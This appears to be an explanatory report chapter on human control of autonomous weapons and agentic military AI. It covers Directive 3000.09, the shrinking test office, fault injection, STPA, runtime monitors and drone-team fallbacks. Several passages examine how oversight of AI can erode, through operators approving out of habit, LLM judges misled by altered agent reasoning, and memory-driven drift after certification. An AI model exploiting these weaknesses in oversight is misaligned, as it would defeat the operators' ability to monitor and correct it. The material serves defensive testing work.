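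## Military rules and test methods for human control

Armed forces rely on rules about how people must be able to control a weapon, and on tests of whether they can, because no program can check a military operation line by line as Lean checks a proof. The main US rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

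### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. A commander might approve every target, or might choose only the area and time in which a weapon may select targets by itself.

The weapon must complete an engagement within limits of time, place and other conditions that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. This policy sets a fallback state that works better for one weapon than for many. If many weapons reach their limits together, their requests for input can pile up, as the robotaxis' requests did in San Francisco. If they all end their engagements instead, they may leave a base undefended.

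The directive's definition of failure includes malfunctions, human error, poor interaction between people and machines, lost communications and jamming. Developers must minimise the probability and consequences of failure, which means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. This explicitly doesn't mean never firing in order to keep the risk as low as possible.

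The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and give clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. One way to do this, according to the directive, is to indicate which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The Patriot officer who ordered launchers to ready in 2003 lacked this information.

After a weapon's initial operational test, any change requires more testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. Testers must look for new operating states, such as a new mode, and test the system's behaviour in each one if the Pentagon's test office directs it. A change in how the system moves between states may require a new test of the whole system.

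Suppose a drone can be locked, idle or autonomous. It can change between these states in six ways, and adding a fourth state for towing raises this to 12. For a team of four such drones, the addition raises the number of combined states from 81 to 256. The directive calls for analysis of unexpected emergent behaviour, but it doesn't specify whether a team counts as one system for retesting.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A substantially changed version needs a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when the need is urgent. Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the reviews if an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. This exemption probably covers Patriot and Aegis when used for missile defence,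 but the rules on testing and interfaces still apply to them.

The directive doesn't cover unarmed machines, so it would not have applied to the accidental command to a Navy drone boat in 2025. It also excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it might not cover a network of software agents that searches intelligence and gives commanders options, such as the Agent Network the Pentagon announced in June 2026. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that links finding a target to striking it should be treated as a weapon system in its own right.

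### An overdue update

The January 2023 text appears to be the latest public version as of early December 2026, although an update is overdue. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in late July. The Pentagon may have issued a new version without publishing it.

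The memorandum also requires a yearly review of the directive. It calls for military AI to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. No company may be able to disable a system that the armed forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. The government therefore keeps the authority to stop a system, but a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault can't switch the system off without that approval.

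Other documents describe a smaller role for operators. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to envision "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true if the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing current practice.

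### A smaller test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the office that directs much of the retesting, to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions there, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, shows that the Pentagon's testing office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026, about half the May figure. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) puts the starting figure at 126. The number of programmes on the testing office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO attributes the shorter list to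 several factors, so the staff cuts may not explain all of it.

The office may be especially likely to miss new autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon often buys new technology through faster routes. Military Times reports that in February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on one such route. Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing whether or not a programme is on the list. But some of its retesting rules depend on the office's direction, and the office can direct fewer retests with fewer staff.

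Outsiders also have less information, because by August 2026 the office had taken its public reports offline, and reading them now requires a Defense Department access card. An official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American military weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is plausible, but the public record of recurring faults in the Navy's shared air picture came from reports like these.

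### Eight assumptions behind military tests

Many test methods assume a kind of system that is becoming less common, so more testers would not solve every problem. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, published in August 2026, reviews 240 testing practices described in 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO. It identifies eight assumptions behind these practices and argues that software agents weaken all of them.

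| Group | What testers assume | Why agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can divide possible behaviour into classes and test a sample from each | An agent can combine its tools in ways nobody listed |
| Specifiability | They know what inputs the system will receive | An agent chooses which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | The system's connections stay fixed | An agent can gain new tools and helper agents after certification |
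| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of the same process | Each step affects the next, so small differences accumulate |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | An agent's memory changes its behaviour without a new software version |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | An agent can reorder its priorities during a mission |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Each agent works from text that another agent has just written |
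| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to intervene | Agents are hard to understand, change over time and act quickly |

One of the review's examples illustrates the first row. A planning system proposes moving two military units. Moving the first, a maintenance unit, between support areas is harmless. Moving the second, which is protecting the main force, would leave that force exposed an hour later. A tester who classed both proposals as "move a unit" might try only the harmless one.

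The assumption about declared changes matters most for the directive's retesting rule. Suppose a system maintains a map of ships and passes it from one watch to the next, along with its own guesses about which ships are hostile. The next officer can't tell the guesses from the observations. The system now behaves differently from when it passed the test, but its version number is the same. The directive requires monitoring for changes that call for more tests, but it doesn't specify whether information stored in the system's memory counts as a change.

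Tests of single agents also miss conflicts between parts that are each correct, like those in the online shop's order system. Testing the whole group helps only if the effect is large enough to measure. The review cites a study in which the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

Testers also cannot simply leave the judging to another language model. In one cited experiment, changing an agent's written reasoning while keeping its actions the same increased such a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

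The review surveys public documents, supplemented by about a dozen interviews, and includes no tests of its own. Classified programmes may already have better methods. The review's argument about agents is mostly inferred from how they work, though the cited experiments support parts of it.

### When approval becomes a rubber stamp

The review identifies supervisability as a problem but doesn't assess it. Assessing it would require experiments with people, which the review's collection of practices doesn't include, and a stable record of how well the system performs. The review therefore proposes ten claims for testers to support that cover the other three groups. Whether an operator can really control a system of agents remains open.

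It does give an example of how control can fade. A system continually recommends new tasks for military units, and officers approve or reject them. The software determines how fast the recommendations arrive, so officers have the least time for each one when the fighting is most intense. They approve more as the system improves, but also as approval becomes a habit. If they approve almost everything, the system is in effect making the decisions.

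The approval rate can't distinguish these two causes. Suppose five of 100 recommendations are bad. A careful officer who catches four of them approves 96, and a careless one approves all 100. If better software reduces the bad recommendations to one, the careful officer approves 99 or 100, and the difference between the two officers falls from four approvals to at most one.

The review advises recording when operators reject a recommendation and why. Testers could also plant ten bad recommendations during an exercise and block any approved ones from reaching a real unit. The careful officer should catch about eight of them and the careless one none.

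### Planting a fault at every handover

Fault injection means planting errors on purpose, and it can test machines as well as officers. In the earlier example of four drones searching for a hiker, drone 2's compass is 10 degrees off when it films a figure 600 m away. Its software therefore places the hiker about 105 m to one side, in the wrong ravine.

Testers first run the search without a fault as a baseline. They then repeat it with an error at one handover, where one part of the team passes information or orders to another. They record whether the receiving part detects the error, how many drones act on it, and how long an operator has to stop them. Then they move to the next handover.

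| Handover | What testers insert | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Compass to Drone 2's software | A heading 10 degrees off | The software compares it with the direction of flight and reports a mismatch |
| Drone 2 to the shared picture | A track 105 m from the true position | The fusion program flags a conflict with Drone 1's sighting |
| Shared picture to task allocation | A false track marked "confirmed" | The program sends one drone to check before it sends others |
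| Task allocation to Drone 3 | An order to search the wrong ravine | Drone 3 reports an empty ravine, and confidence in the track falls |
| Shared picture to the operator | A false track that looks normal | The operator compares the video with the terrain |
| Operator to the drones | A cancellation that reaches only Drone 3 | The screen shows that Drone 4 has not confirmed it |

Testers need to insert false tracks after the first check, as well as break the compass, to test the second check properly. If the first check catches 90% of the errors, 100 trials with a bad compass give the second check only about ten errors to catch. Testers can try the second check 100 times by inserting a false track after the first check in each trial.

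The number of trials grows quickly when testers combine faults. With six handovers and five types of error at each, such as a wrong, late, missing, repeated or overconfident message, there are 30 single faults and 375 pairs of faults at different handovers. Running each 20-minute test 20 times would take 200 hours for the single faults and 2,500 for the pairs. Most of these trials can use simulated drones, but simulation can't show whether a tired operator would notice the track. For language-model agents, testers could choose faults from a list such as MAST.

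Fault injection shows what happens after a fault, but not how often the fault will occur. It also finds only the problems that testers thought to plant.

### Looking for unsafe orders

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) helps testers decide which faults to plant. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it to find accidents that can happen even when every component works as designed. It treats safety as a control problem and has four steps.

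1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the search team, one loss is failing to find the hiker in time. One hazard is that the team searches the wrong ravine while the map marks the right one as finished.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. The operator directs the allocation program, the program directs the drones, and the drones send back tracks and video.
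3. They take each order in turn and ask how it could be unsafe. It could be missing when someone needs it, harmful when given, badly timed, or in force for too long or too short a time.
4. They work out why each of these might happen, then write requirements to prevent it.

Take the operator's order to cancel Drone 2's track:

| How the order could be unsafe | Possible reason | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
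| The operator doesn't give it | The false track looks normal on the map | Show Drone 2's heading beside its direction of flight |
| The operator cancels the correct track instead | Two sightings disagree, and the screen doesn't show which drone made which | Show the source of every track |
| The operator gives it too late | Drones 3 and 4 set off as soon as the track appears | Send one drone to check before the others leave |
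| It doesn't stay in force | Drone 2 sends the same false position a second later, which creates a new track | Let the operator block a drone as a source, and keep the block until someone lifts it |

The failure in the last row is easy to miss in an ordinary test. The cancel button works and the track disappears, so the tester records a success, but the track returns a moment later.

STPA doesn't estimate probabilities, so a team can't use it alone to decide which hazards to deal with first. It also depends on the diagram, which goes out of date if an agent starts using a new source of data. The analysts then have to examine the new connection.

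### Handing over to a simpler controller

When a hazard leaves no time for an operator to react, a machine can use a runtime monitor, a small program that tracks the machine as it operates. If the machine approaches a limit, the monitor switches control from the main software to a simpler program. That program can do only a few things, such as brake and climb, but engineers can check it thoroughly. Engineers call this a Simplex architecture.

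The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still prevent the accident. Suppose Drone 3 is flying towards the side of the ravine. The monitor should switch when

d ≤ D + ε + vτ + v²/(2a).

Here d is the measured distance to the rock, D is the clearance the drone must keep, and ε is the largest expected error in d. v is the drone's speed, τ is the longest delay before braking starts, and a is the drone's deceleration when it brakes. The drone travels vτ during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking.

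With D = 10 m, ε = 3 m, v = 10 m/s, τ = 0.5 s and a = 4 m/s², the monitor switches at 10 + 3 + 5 + 12.5 = 30.5 m. At half the speed, it switches at just under 19 m. The formula assumes that the drone doesn't speed up during the delay, so designers should use the highest speed it could reach. They also need a larger distance for switching back, perhaps 40 m, or the monitor could switch back and forth at the boundary.

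The monitor needs its own measurements. If it calculates d from a map and a position that is 105 m wrong, a 3 m allowance for error is useless. A rangefinder pointed at the rock would be much safer. Even with perfect measurements, this monitor would only keep Drone 3 from hitting the sides of the ravine, and the drone could still spend an hour searching the wrong one.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* describes programs that check a software agent's proposed actions against written rules and block any that break them before they take effect. These programs work well for precise limits, such as which actions need prior approval, but a rule like "follow the commander's intent" is too vague for a program to check.

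### When every drone falls back at once

A fallback that is safe for one drone can be dangerous for a team. Suppose the false track has drawn Drones 1, 3 and 4 into the same ravine, stacked almost vertically at 10, 25 and 40 m above the ground. A gust pushes all three towards the rock, and each drone's monitor switches control to a program that brakes, climbs at 2 m/s and hovers at 80 m.

The drones stay 15 m apart for the first 20 seconds. Drone 4 then stops at 80 m while the others keep climbing. Drone 3 comes within 10 m of it 2.5 seconds later and reaches the same height 5 seconds after that. Each drone would have passed this test if it had flown alone.

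If the monitors also treat other drones as obstacles, Drone 3 stops below Drone 4, and Drone 1 stops below Drone 3. This prevents the collision but may leave the lower drones in the ravine, where the gusts are. It would be better to assign the drones different heights, such as 80, 95 and 110 m, with the highest drone going to the highest position. Assigning heights by drone number might force one drone to climb through another's position.

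The team therefore needs its own condition. If pᵢ(t) is the position of drone i at time t after the switch, then every pair of drones must satisfy

‖pᵢ(t) − pⱼ(t)‖ ≥ D for all t until both are safe.

The planner has to keep the drones in positions from which they could all fall back at once and still meet this condition. This calculation requires up-to-date positions, which the drones may lack if the fault is in the radio. A simple alternative is to let only one drone into a ravine at a time, but this slows the search.

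Drones can also run out of battery while waiting to land if they all return home at once. If each landing takes 30 seconds and there is one pad, the last of n drones waits 30(n − 1) seconds. With five minutes of battery in reserve, 11 drones can land safely. Fifty drones would need a reserve of 24.5 minutes, longer than the whole battery life of the drones at Fort Campbell.

### Learning in the field or in trials

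Methods like these take time, and people who want to field weapons faster argue that delay also harms people. In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo also calls for interim or time-limited approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said that it wouldn't accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

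The best argument for this side is that trials can't reproduce everything that happens in use. The Patriots' false tracks in 2003 appeared when about 60 batteries were in the region, far more than a test range is likely to hold. Enemies also change tactics. If an enemy changes its jamming every two months and approval takes six, the test results will be out of date by the time approval is granted. Even the August review of test practice says that some evidence about agents can come only from service. These points show that people learn things from field use that they miss in trials, but not that they learn the most from it.

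Testers reply that some failures are too rare to learn about from ordinary missions. Suppose a compass fault and a lost cancellation each occur in one mission out of 1,000, and the team crashes only if both happen. If the faults are independent, they coincide once in a million missions. There is only a 1% chance of seeing the combination in 10,000 missions, but testers can plant both faults and produce it in an afternoon. Those 10,000 missions would, however, show any single fault that occurs at this rate about ten times, even one that nobody thought to plant.

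The two faults may not be independent, because heavy jamming could both disturb the compass and block the cancellation. They could then occur together often in a major battle but almost never on quiet patrols, so a good record in the field would be misleading.

Some evidence also suggests that lessons from the field get lost. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October audit that surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Some of the ten were at an early stage, so this may change. But nobody can learn much from a fielded system without recording what it does. Lessons from trials are also lost when nobody acts on them, as when the Army largely ignored Patriot test findings before 2003.

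It also matters who judges the test results. William LaPlante, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that an independent office is needed because a programme's managers and builders may not admit that they tested it badly. The Pentagon plans to have a first version of an Autonomous Warfare Command ready by 1 October 2027 to speed up the use of uncrewed systems, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A Senate proposal for a similar command would give it authority over its own operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Such a command could act on test results quickly, but it would be judging systems it was under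 pressure to field.

Time-limited approval could satisfy part of both arguments. The August review recommends setting conditions under which test evidence expires and naming a person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. A commander could field three drones for two months, record every handover, and extend the approval only after someone had examined the records and run the joint-fault trials.

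The counter-drone memo is less careful about combinations. If one service has already cleared a component or configuration, others facing the same threat must use that service's documentation to speed up their own approvals. This avoids repetition when the system and its use are the same. But if the Army has cleared a radar and the Navy has cleared an interceptor drone, neither set of documents shows what the drone will do if it receives a false track from that radar.
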